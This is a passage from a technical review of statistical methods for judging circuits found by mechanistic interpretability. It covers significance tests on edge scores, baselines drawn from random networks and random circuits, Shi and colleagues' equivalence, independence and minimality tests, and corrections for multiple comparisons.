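| 0.5 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 99 |
| 50 | 0.2 | about 9,600 |

Méloux and colleagues find coefficients of around 0.5 for exact edge scores in GPT-2 small and above 1 for EAP scores, so a typical edge would pass this test with a handful of prompts. This is compatible with the same paper's emphasis on how unstable circuits are, because the test checks only whether an average differs from zero, whereas a circuit depends on how thousands of averages compare with each other.

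Using EAP scores also changes the null hypothesis, which becomes that the average linear estimate is zero. That estimate can be wrong in the same direction on every prompt, and adding prompts reduces the sampling error but not this bias.

The t-test assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, which can fail when n is small and a few prompts have extreme scores. The sign test avoids this assumption by counting only the direction of each effect. If an edge were equally likely to raise or lower the logit difference, the count would follow the same distribution as the number of heads in tosses of a fair coin. An edge that lowers the logit difference on 61 of 100 prompts has a p-value of 0.035, and one that lowers it on 60 has a p-value of 0.057.

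The sign test, however, has a different null hypothesis. Suppose an edge lowers the logit difference by 0.01 on 90 prompts and raises it by 0.09 on the other 10. Its mean effect is zero, so t is zero, but the sign test strongly rejects its null hypothesis.

A bootstrap interval still estimates the mean but makes weaker assumptions about the shape of the data. It spans the middle 95% of the means from thousands of resampled datasets. If the interval excludes zero, the edge is significant at about the 5% level. Extra resamples make its endpoints more precise but don't narrow it.

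*In-Context Fixation* (2026) applies such tests to whole attention layers. It studies classification prompts whose worked examples have misleading labels. For each test item, it takes the outputs of three attention layers of Pythia-1B, a small open model, from a run with correct labels and inserts them into the run with misleading labels. This raised the output probability under study from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the runs with correct labels. The paper calls 0.431 and 0.443 statistically indistinguishable. But its 95% interval for the share of the gap that patching closed runs from 84.2% to 111.7%, so the data are also consistent with patching leaving 15% of the gap open.

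The same paper shows the advantage of comparing methods on the same items. Patching in an average over other items closed 108.1% of the gap, with an interval of 91.4% to 123.5%. The two intervals overlap heavily, but the difference between the methods was significant under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p < 0.0001). That test ranks the per-item differences by size, so variation that affects both methods equally cancels out.

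### What counts as one observation

All these tests assume that prompts are independent draws, but prompts from the same template are not independent. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples 16 groups of vocabulary instead of single prompts, and it uses √16 as the divisor in its standard errors, regardless of how many prompts each group contains.

The difference can be large. In an invented example, a researcher patches an edge on 1,600 prompts, 100 from each of 16 templates. The edge's true average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.10, and its effects within a template vary with a standard deviation of 0.30. The observed mean is 0.03. Treating the prompts as independent gives a standard error of about 0.008 and a t of 3.8. Allowing for the templates gives

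standard error = √(0.10²/16 + 0.30²/1600) = 0.026

and a t of only 1.1. Generating more prompts from the same templates would hardly help, because the first term under the square root alone keeps the standard error at 0.025 or above. If the claim is about IOI sentences in general, the researcher needs more templates. If it is only about these 16, the smaller standard error is nearly right.

### Significance, size and rank

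Because t grows with the square root of n, enough prompts make nearly any nonzero effect significant. Few edges are likely to have a population effect of exactly zero, since nearly every component passes slightly different outputs downstream on the two prompts. With enough prompts, a test against zero could therefore find most of the network's edges significant.

Brain researchers have met the same problem in functional MRI (fMRI), which measures activity in thousands of voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which a few people each did a simple visual task over 100 scanning runs. With the usual five to ten runs, only small areas appeared active, but the number of active voxels kept rising as the researchers analyzed more runs. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes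 with simple tasks* reports significant changes in nearly all brain regions, including some that nobody expected to be involved. The regions that textbooks associate with each task still had the strongest responses, so they could be distinguished from the rest of the brain by the size of their response, though no longer by significance.

Circuit discovery also relies on the size of effects when it ranks edges and keeps the top k. Ranking needs much more data than a test against zero. For example, suppose two edges have independent effects with population means of 0.011 and 0.010, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 across prompts. With 100 prompts, each sample mean has a standard error of 0.001, so t is around 11 for one edge and 10 for the other, and both effects are clearly nonzero. But the difference between the sample means has an expected value of 0.001 and a standard error of 0.0014,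 so the weaker edge ranks higher in 24% of samples.

If the cut-off for the circuit falls between these edges, about one sample in four includes the wrong edge. Reducing that to one in twenty would take about 540 prompts, while about seven are enough to show that either edge's effect differs from zero.

The assumption of independence matters because researchers normally score all edges on the same prompts. If the two effects tend to be large on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.9, most of the variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the order is wrong only about 1% of the time. If one effect tends to be large when the other is small, the order is wrong more often than under independence. A researcher who cares about the order should therefore test the per-prompt differences between the two scores, not just check whether their separate confidence intervals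 overlap.

### Choosing the null hypothesis

Rejecting the null hypothesis of zero effect establishes little more than the direction of an edge's average effect on D. It does not establish even the direction for some output measures, such as KL divergence, which is never negative and so has an average above zero if patching changes the output on even one prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that requiring a hypothesis to leave exactly zero unexplained effect on every prompt was too strict for real networks, because they would have had to include nearly every node or severely shrink the set of prompts. They instead report the proportion of the effect that a hypothesis explains.

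A more useful null hypothesis sets a minimum size, θ, and states that the edge's effect is no larger than θ. The test statistic becomes

t = (|mean| − θ) / standard error

Suppose the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences is 3.4, and the researcher decides that an edge matters if it accounts for more than 1% of that gap, so the threshold θ is 0.034. With 100 prompts, an edge with a mean effect of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.30 is significant against zero, but its t against θ is 0.87. Passing would take about 400 prompts. An edge with a true effect of 0.006 should almost never pass, and more prompts make a false positive less likely.

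Kramár and colleagues check for missed nodes with the reverse null hypothesis, that the effect is at least θ. Testing each edge against both null hypotheses shows whether its effect is larger than θ, smaller than θ, or undecided without more data. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.30, the edge with an effect of 0.006 is still undecided, while with 10,000 prompts its effect is clearly below θ. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose θ. Statistical theory doesn't establish 1% as the right figure, and an edge below it may still matter in combination with others.

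Comparing an edge's effect with those of other edges avoids choosing a minimum effect size. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) does this informally for attention heads, counting a head as detected if its effect is two standard deviations from the mean effect. The standard deviation is taken across heads, so collecting more prompts does not make every head significant. With one common choice of corrupted prompt and the logit difference as the measure, the rule detects seven heads for IOI in GPT-2 small, whereas the circuit found by Wang and colleagues has 26. A few heads with very strong effects raise the standard deviation, which raises the threshold for all the others.

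Newer work directly compares candidate components with random ones. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches activations from a donor prompt into a set of heads and requires the improvement to exceed that from patching an equal number of random heads outside the circuit. This rules out the possibility that patching any heads would have helped as much. A second control uses a donor prompt with the same rule but different random tokens, which shows how much of the improvement does not depend on the particular tokens.

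Comparing an edge with random components shows only how large its effect is relative to theirs. If the null hypothesis is that an edge's effect is at or below the 95th percentile of all edges, then about 1,600 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small will exceed that limit by definition, whether or not the model can do the task. An edge can also pass this test with a tiny effect, or fail it in a network where many edges matter equally. Shi and colleagues build a stricter comparison from edges that they add to a circuit at random.

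### The dead salmon

A baseline of random edges from a trained network still reflects that network's training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should also run the same analysis on networks with random weights and compare the results.

The name comes from Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They tested each voxel for a change in signal between photographs and rest, with a p-value cut-off of 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight. In the journal version by Bennett and colleagues, a smaller region in the spinal column also appeared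 active. After they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels were significant, even at a relaxed level of 0.25.

*Go Figure*, a paper on images in neuroscience, argues that people often cite the dead salmon study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, when its message was simply to correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea, defining a dead salmon as a case in which a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. Correcting for the number of tests removes the easy cases, but not the harder ones, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

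The proposed test works as follows.

1. Run the method on the trained network and compute a measure of success, T. For a circuit, this could be its faithfulness.
2. Give the network new random weights, run the whole method again and compute T for the result. Repeat this B times.
3. Count how many random networks did at least as well as the trained one, add 1, and divide by B + 1.

If 2 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 3/101, or 0.03. The 1 added to both counts is for the trained network, which under the null hypothesis is one more draw from the same set. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to reach 0.048.

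The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. The experiments do not test edges or circuits. Each one compares the model with 100 randomised versions of it.

The first probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model. They did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model. But the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer, although later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks. The paper cautions that the other layers still contain this information. Much of it is already present in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

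A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. Here the random versions kept the trained token vectors, and only the layers above them were randomised. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the token vectors, and by the end of the network they were about 25 standard deviations above the random versions. Comparing the trained layers only with guessing would have made it look as if they supplied information that was mostly in the token vectors already.

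For circuits, the comparison with random networks is harder to set up. Head 8.6 in a random network does not correspond to head 8.6 in the trained one, so researchers cannot compare edges one by one. They have to compare a summary instead, such as the largest edge score or the faithfulness of the best circuit. The usual faithfulness ratio is also unreliable here because it divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, which is close to zero in an untrained network that has not learned to favour either Mary or John.

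Comparison with random networks is also a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-2 small almost always chooses the right name in IOI, so it has clearly learned something a random network lacks. Beating the random network does not show that the proposed edges are responsible.

Failure to beat a random network is also ambiguous, because random networks can already perform some tasks. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embedding layers of transformers and left everything between them random. These models could still do modular arithmetic, add decimal numbers and check whether parentheses balance. A component that does no better than its random counterpart may therefore still contribute to the behaviour. The test shows only that training the component's weights was not necessary for the measured result.

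Researchers can narrow the comparison by randomising less. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising the weights of a single block, applying a random rotation to one layer's activations, shuffling the labels or using a checkpoint saved partway through training. Randomising one block tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned. Using a checkpoint from before the model could do IOI would test whether the proposed circuit appeared along with the behaviour, which is closer to what circuit researchers want to know. None of these comparisons requires retraining the model, and several need no more than one forward pass each. The paper does not demand such tests for exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

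## Do published circuits pass tests against random edges and random circuits?

Published circuits do much better than random ones, but the few that researchers have tested mostly fail stricter checks of whether they contain the whole mechanism and nothing else. The main evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who tested six circuits from earlier papers. They start from the circuit hypothesis, the idea that a language model carries out each capability through a small subnetwork. If this is true, the circuit alone should perform the task as well as the full model, the model should be unable to perform it without the circuit, and every edge in the circuit should be necessary.

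Wang and colleagues had already checked the IOI circuit for two similar properties, completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it includes every component that plays a role in the task. To check this, they knocked out the same components in the circuit and in the full model and compared how the two behaved. For minimality, they took each component v and looked for a set K of other components such that removing v after K clearly changed the score. This way, a component still counts even if a backup would otherwise take over its work.

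Both checks require a search through many subsets of the circuit. Shi and colleagues also object that neither has a reference distribution to show how large a difference would be meaningful. Completeness is also a demanding standard because a complete circuit must include any component that affects the behaviour only after the main circuit is removed. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) therefore suggests the weaker criteria of sufficiency (the circuit alone should produce the behaviour) and necessity (removing the circuit should remove the behaviour).

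### Equivalence and independence

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model one input at a time. The researcher scores both on the task, for instance by logit difference, and records which did better. If the circuit is as good as the model, each should win about half the time. The null hypothesis is

|P(circuit outscores model) − 1/2| < ε

where ε is a tolerance, which Shi and colleagues set to 0.1. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share of wins and one half. Rejection means that the circuit and the model are not equivalent, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject.

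A circuit passes this test unless the data reject its equivalence to the model, so the test is easier to pass with less data. With 100 inputs, a circuit passes if it beats the model on 32 to 68 of them. With 20 inputs, it passes with 4 to 16 wins. A circuit whose true rate of beating the model is 24% would fail about 96% of the time with 100 inputs but only 26% of the time with 20. Drug trials avoid this problem by reversing the null hypothesis. They assume that two treatments differ by more than a set margin, so a small trial cannot establish that they are equivalent.

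The test also ignores how far the circuit's score is from the model's. A circuit fails if it scores 0.01 below the model on every input, but passes if it scores 2.0 above the model on half the inputs and 2.0 below it on the other half.

The independence test checks whether a circuit's complement, the part of the model that remains after the circuit is knocked out, still has information about the task. If the circuit is solely responsible for the task, the complement should have none, and its score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score on that input. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are statistically independent. The test has four steps.

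1. Score the full model and the complement on every input.
2. Measure how strongly the two lists of scores depend on each other, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).
3. Shuffle the model's scores among the inputs, which breaks any real relationship, and compute HSIC again. Repeat many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the original data.

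HSIC compares inputs in pairs. It is high if inputs with similar scores under the full model also tend to have similar scores under the complement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it can detect curved relationships, such as a U shape. Its size depends on the scale of the scores and on a bandwidth setting that determines how close two scores must be to count as similar, so the raw values mean little without the shuffled values for comparison.

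Rejection means that information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit, and again a circuit passes when the test fails to reject. But testing for independence is an imperfect way to check that the complement cannot do the task. Suppose the logit difference after the knockout is 2.0 on every IOI prompt, while the full model averages 3.5. The complement still picks the right name every time, but the circuit passes because a constant is independent of everything. Now suppose the complement always picks the wrong name, but its logit difference and the full model's are both higher when the right name is common. The two logit differences are dependent, so the circuit fails even though the complement cannot do the task.

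### Comparing an edge with edges from an inflated circuit

For minimality, Shi and colleagues measure how much each edge contributes to the circuit. They remove the edge from the circuit, with everything outside the circuit already patched, and average the absolute change in the score over the inputs:

δ(e, C) = average of |score of C − score of C without e|

To decide whether δ is large enough to matter, they need to know what it looks like for an unnecessary edge. They cannot take unnecessary edges from the circuit itself, since finding those is the purpose of the test. Instead they make some:

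1. Draw a random path through the model from the input to the output. It must contain at least one edge that is not in the circuit.
2. Add the path to the circuit. The result is an inflated circuit.
3. Pick one of the new edges at random, remove it from the inflated circuit and record the change in score.
4. Repeat with a new path each time. Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 random edges for IOI and Greater-Than and 1,000 for each of the other circuits.

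Shi and colleagues compare a candidate edge with random edges in what they call a tail test. The null hypothesis is that the candidate edge has a larger effect than a random edge with probability greater than q\*, which they set to 0.9. The statistic is the share of random edges with a smaller effect than the candidate, and its p-value comes from the binomial distribution. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the edge is unnecessary, and a single unnecessary edge makes the circuit fail.

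Suppose a candidate edge beats 8,900 of 10,000 random edges. If its true probability of winning were 0.9, it would win 9,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 30. The observed count is 3.3 standard deviations below that average, so the p-value is about 0.0005.

Whether an edge's p-value is low enough for the edge to count as unnecessary depends on the size of the circuit. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of edges tested. At a significance level of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.001 for a circuit with 50 edges and 0.00005 for one with 1,000. An edge with a p-value between those cut-offs would count as unnecessary in the smaller circuit but not in the larger one. Researchers usually regard Bonferroni as strict because it makes a discovery harder to claim. Here the discovery is an unnecessary edge,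 so the correction makes it easier for a circuit to pass, especially a large one.

The p-value also depends on the number of random edges. An edge that beats 890 of 1,000 random edges wins as often as the edge in the example, but its p-value is about 0.16. With a million random edges, an edge that beat 899,000 would have the same p-value as the one in the example. Researchers can draw as many random edges as their computing budget allows, so the p-value can become very small without any new prompts. The p-value accounts only for chance in which random edges were drawn. The effects are averages over one fixed set of prompts, and a new set could change them.

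The requirement to beat 90% of random edges is strict. An edge no different from the random ones would beat about half of them. An edge that beats 85% is clearly above average, but with 10,000 comparisons the test still classes it as unnecessary.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues checked the tests on two circuits compiled with Tracr, which translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The researcher therefore knows exactly which edges the computation uses. One model reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are an "x".

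The remaining four circuits come from trained models. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The Docstring circuit is in a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The induction circuit is in a two-layer model that continues "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Shi and colleagues replaced missing edges with zeros for the induction circuit and with values from corrupted prompts for the other three.

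| | Compiled (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Share of inputs on which the circuit beats the model | – | 3% | 24% | 7% | 10% |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| p-value for independence | 1.000 | 0.669 | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.01 |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | disputed |

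The original table marks these results with ticks and crosses. A tick must mean that the null hypothesis was retained, although the caption defines it as rejected. Rejection counts against the circuit in all three tests, and the induction circuit has a tick for independence despite a p-value of 0.669, which is too high to reject the null. The paper's text also treats retaining the null as a pass, and the table above follows the text.

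None of the four circuits from trained models is equivalent to its model. Low statistical power cannot explain their low share of wins on this test. The IOI circuit comes closest, but loses on three out of four inputs. The circuits may still be good approximations, since a circuit can lose nearly every time by a small margin. For instance, the Greater-Than circuit of Hanna, Liu and Variengien kept nearly nine-tenths of the model's score, though Shi and colleagues tested a simplified version of it.

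For the compiled circuits, two of the three passes are little evidence that the tests work. A compiled circuit gives exactly the same output as its model, so neither ever outscores the other. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the sign test cannot be applied here and enter a pass because the two are equivalent by construction. Read literally, the null hypothesis would be false, because the circuit outscores the model on 0% of inputs. The independence result is probably uninformative too. If the compiled model solves its task perfectly, its score is the same on every input, so no complement could depend on it. Only the minimality test is meaningfully checked, and it correctly finds every edge in both compiled circuits significant.

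The induction circuit is the only one from a trained model to pass the independence test, but the result is less impressive for two reasons. First, the test used only 40 sequences of 300 tokens. If each sequence supplies one score, that is a small sample for detecting a weak relationship, and Shi and colleagues state that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real violations. Second, the induction circuit is the only one of the four that they tested by replacing knocked-out edges with zeros. On the other tasks, the corrupted prompts share material with the clean ones, such as the sentence frame or the century, so a knocked-out edge still carries information that varies from input to input. This could produce a relationship between the complement's scores and the model's even if the circuit leaves out none of the mechanism. Using zeros for all four circuits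 would show how much of the difference is due to the circuits themselves.

The p-values also have a small flaw. The published procedure divides the number of higher-scoring shuffles by the total number of shuffles, without adding 1 to both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that adding 1 is needed to keep false positives at the stated rate. Without it, the p-value can be exactly zero. The correction would probably change none of the verdicts. With 100 shuffles, for example, it would raise a p-value of 0.01 to 0.02.

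### Are the failed edges really unnecessary?

The minimality test assumes that a random path is useless to the circuit. Shi and colleagues state this assumption, but their independence results give a reason to doubt it. For IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, the complement's scores depend on the model's, which suggests that some relevant edges lie outside the circuit. If a random path includes one of these edges, removing it from the inflated circuit changes the score a lot, which raises the standard that candidate edges have to meet. An incomplete circuit may therefore look less minimal than it is.

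The opposite problem arises if the random edges have almost no effect. An edge in the circuit can then have a larger effect than 90% of them even if its effect is tiny. Shi and colleagues give this as the reason they could remove a few edges from the Docstring circuit, which they describe as minimal, without affecting its faithfulness.

Their paper gives conflicting results for the Docstring circuit. In the main table and the text around it, Docstring passes the minimality test. According to the appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits pass, and fewer than half of the Docstring edges differ significantly from the reference distribution. Part of the conflict could come from edges that are neither significantly better nor significantly worse than the 90% standard, which would not fail the test but would not count as significant either. This does not explain why the appendix leaves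 Docstring off the list of circuits that pass, so Docstring's result is best treated as unknown.

Shi and colleagues tested the IOI and Greater-Than circuits more directly. They removed edges from each circuit one after another, starting with those that had the smallest effect, and measured faithfulness as they went. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little or no loss of faithfulness. Their plots go up to at least 234 removed edges for Greater-Than and 963 for IOI, so they could remove more than a hundred edges from the Greater-Than circuit and around two hundred from the IOI circuit.

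This experiment is better evidence than the minimality test that both circuits contain superfluous edges. It doesn't depend on random paths, and it removes the edges together. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it could class two edges as unnecessary when each is merely a substitute for the other. In the IOI circuit, faithfulness rises and falls as more edges are removed, which Shi and colleagues link to heads that push against the right answer. How faithful the remaining circuit looks therefore depends on where a researcher stops removing edges.

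Shi and colleagues suggest that the minimality test could replace the arbitrary threshold τ in ACDC with a principled one. The new threshold would at least adapt to the scale of effects in each network. But the researcher still has to choose q\* and a way of drawing random paths, and different choices would result in a different set of edges.

### Random circuits as a standard of faithfulness

The sufficiency test compares the candidate circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits, rather than with the full model's performance. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until the circuit has the desired number of edges. They measure faithfulness as the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, so a lower value means a more faithful circuit.

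The null hypothesis is that the candidate has a probability below q\*, again 0.9, of being more faithful than a random circuit. The test statistic is the share of random circuits that the candidate beats. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, so the candidate must beat at least 96 of them for the null to be rejected at the 5% level. Rejection counts in the circuit's favour here, so low power makes the test harder to pass.

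Using larger random circuits makes the comparison stricter. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The Docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

A small circuit beating a random circuit with 90% of the model is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose each edge had an independent 90% chance of being in the random circuit. Of 234 particular edges, the random circuit would lack about 23 on average, and the probability that it contained all of them would be about 2 in 100 billion. For 24 particular edges, that probability would be 8%. A large random circuit is therefore very likely to lack some of a large mechanism's edges, and every missing edge carries corrupted information. The real sampling method draws whole paths, so these figures are only a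 rough guide, but they show why results for circuits of different sizes are hard to compare.

Shi and colleagues also compared candidate circuits with random circuits of different sizes. If the circuit hypothesis were exactly right, a random circuit should match the candidate only when it contains the candidate. They estimated how often random circuits of each size contain the candidate, and found that the candidate's advantage fell roughly as that probability rose. The Induction and Docstring circuits had similar advantages over random circuits but different probabilities of being contained in a random circuit. From this, they conclude that the Induction circuit fits the hypothesis better.

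Comparing a candidate with random circuits of the same size is a much weaker test. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small and applied it to seven behaviours it had not seen in training. Its circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges and faithfulness scores of roughly 0.8 to 1. For each behaviour, a random subgraph of equal size scored 0.00. A few hundred random edges out of 32,000 are unlikely to form a useful route from the input to the output, so nearly any working circuit would pass this test.

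Beating random circuits does not show that a circuit is better than its close competitors. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same discovery method found for the same task, and checks whether the more faithful one also performs better on held-out data. In one set of circuits from EAP-IG, the more faithful circuit did worse in 24.4% of comparisons when the missing edges had values from other prompts, and in 46.2% when they had average values, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The sufficiency test counts comparisons of this kind, so its results are most trustworthy when the gap in faithfulness is large.

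### Knocking out the circuit

Partial necessity is the weaker version of the independence test. It requires only that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. The null hypothesis is that the probability of this is at most q\*. The statistic is the share of random circuits whose removal does less damage than removing the candidate, and rejecting the null hypothesis counts in the candidate's favour.

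Shi and colleagues ran the test with two reference distributions. When they drew random circuits only from edges outside the candidate, all four circuits passed, so the edges in each circuit matter more to the task than a typical set of edges that earlier researchers left out. When they drew from the whole model, so that a random circuit could include some of the candidate's own edges, induction, IOI and Greater-Than passed and Docstring did not. Docstring's failure to pass doesn't establish that the random circuits did significantly more damage, although the table that reports the result implies this by describing a cross as the converse of a pass. The Docstring circuit may do more damage than most random circuits, but not reliably more than 90% of them.

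They then increased the size of the random circuits, expecting that knocking out a large enough one would do more damage than knocking out the candidate circuit. For IOI and Greater-Than, this never happened, and even knocking out the complete model did less damage.

The likely reason is that "knocking out" an edge here means giving it a corrupted value. Knocking out every edge therefore produces the corrupted run, which in the invented IOI example from the first section lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.1. If only the circuit is corrupted, the other components still receive clean information, and some of them may reduce the logit difference further. Suppose it falls to −1.0. The squared distance from the full model is then 4.5² = 20.3, compared with 3.4² = 11.6 for the corrupted run. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found something similar for Greater-Than, where corrupting the circuit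 alone pushed the score well below zero.

When Shi and colleagues used zeros instead, the anomaly disappeared, and the candidate's relative importance fell steadily as the random circuits grew. They conclude that the damage from knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge it, particularly when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts. The knockout can leave the rest of the model in a conflicting state, so a circuit can score well on this test without containing everything the task needs.

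*Query Circuits* (2025) found a different weakness in knockout tests. It searches for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question, then checks whether that circuit is necessary by measuring the faithfulness of its complement. On nine categories of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, complements had low, nearly random faithfulness whichever discovery method had produced the circuit, even though the circuits differed in quality. Splitting a mechanism in two can leave both halves unable to work, so low faithfulness in the complement does not show that the circuit works.

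Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues and one other paper for the claim that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. This fairly describes the equivalence and independence results, although "many" is an overstatement for four circuits in small models. The circuits mostly passed the tests that Shi and colleagues named sufficiency and partial necessity, which have milder standards.

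### Stricter comparisons since 2025

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes these tests as the closest existing version of the practice it recommends, though it recommends drawing the reference distribution from randomised networks. Other recent work keeps the trained network but searches within it for a stronger baseline to compare the circuit against.

One option is the circuit for another task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with between two and four billion parameters. They scored attention heads and MLP layers on 1,000 prompts per task and defined the circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. As a control, they removed a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the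 same number of heads and the same number of MLP layers. Their measure of necessity is

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

Necessity was clearly positive for five of the six tasks, all except Boolean logic, so those circuits passed a version of the partial necessity test. Matching the random sets to the circuit by component type makes this control fairer than matching by size alone. In one model, MLP layers made up about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit, and a random set with fewer MLP layers might do less damage for that reason alone.

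Li and Subramani then removed the circuits of the other five tasks. With EAP-IG scores, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did on average. With relevance patching, another scoring method, the gap was 5.4 points. Removing the circuit for addition could reduce accuracy on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions. The circuits overlapped heavily, and in one model most of the components common to all six were MLP layers.

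This exposes a limit of random controls drawn from outside the circuit. If some components are important to almost everything the model does, a discovery method will put them in every circuit, and the controls will never contain them. Each circuit then beats its controls even if it contains nothing specific to its task. Li and Subramani did find some specificity when they built circuits from individual MLP neurons, a finer level at which removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing the others. At the coarser level, addition stood out in a separate test, where removing components that were in its circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

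Their circuits consist of whole components, so the result may not carry over to the edge circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, because two tasks can use the same MLP layer through different edges. Running the partial necessity test on the IOI edges with the Greater-Than circuit as the comparison would be a simple way to find out, since both circuits are in GPT-2 small. It should take little computing time, as Shi and colleagues' software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single graphics card.

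Researchers can also match individual edges more closely. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how strongly pairs of components are coupled. In GPT-2, 47% of the pairs of attention heads were significant against a theoretical null distribution, far too many to be useful for selecting edges. The paper therefore compares each pair only with others that have the same type of connection and are the same number of layers apart. It subtracts the group's median from each pair's score and divides by a measure of the group's spread that a few extreme pairs cannot distort. Shi and colleagues do not match their random paths this way, so an edge between neighbouring layers may be compared with edges that span the whole model. The same grouping would work for δ, although the coupling scores are not patching effects.

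Tests can also help choose a circuit, not just judge a finished one. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) looks for circuits in an adapter, a small module added to a model and trained to produce a new behaviour. It ranks the adapter's features by importance, tests the top K for increasing values of K on prompts set aside for verification, and chooses the first circuit that passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency. To pass the sufficiency test, the circuit must produce the behaviour as well as the intact model does on the same prompts. The necessity test uses an exact count instead of a tolerance, so a circuit that omits a rarely active mechanism cannot pass.

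Unlike top-k selection, this ties the size of the circuit to a stated standard. The separate prompts also prevent the search from being judged on the data that guided it. But the procedure runs a test for each value of K, and a circuit that is too small may pass by luck. Testing more sizes therefore makes it more likely that the search will stop too early.

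## How are thousands of edge tests corrected for multiple comparisons?

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. If a researcher tests each one at the 5% level and none affects the task, about 1,625 will still be significant. The expected number of false positives is m × α, the number of tests times the significance level, whether or not the tests are independent. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives a smaller example, where 60 tests of true null hypotheses produce three false positives on average. If the researcher finds 2,000 significant edges, probably about 400 of those effects are real, but the list doesn't show which ones.

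### Two error rates

A correction makes the cut-off stricter in order to limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Dubey and Huo (2025), in *Most Powerful Test with Exact Family-Wise Error Rate Control*, write V for the number of false positives and R for the number of significant results:

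FWER = P(V > 0)

FDR = E[V/R], with V/R counted as 0 when R is 0

Any procedure that keeps the FWER at or below 5% also keeps the FDR at or below 5%, because V/R is never more than 1 and is 0 when there are no false positives. The reverse is not true. If 400 edges are significant at an FDR of 5%, about 20 of them are probably false positives, whereas a procedure that controls the FWER at 5% has at least a 95% chance of producing none.

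The choice between FWER and FDR control depends on how the researcher will use the edges. Dubey and Huo describe FWER control as the standard where even one false positive has serious consequences, as in clinical trials. It suits a claim about one particular edge, such as the one from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9. FDR control suits a list of candidates for further patching. A circuit falls between these two cases, because twenty useless edges among 400 may barely change its faithfulness but would mislead someone trying to work out what each edge does.

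### Four corrections

Each of the four common corrections can be applied to a list of p-values sorted from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎.

- **Bonferroni** counts a result as significant if p ≤ α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the FWER is at most m × α/m = α.
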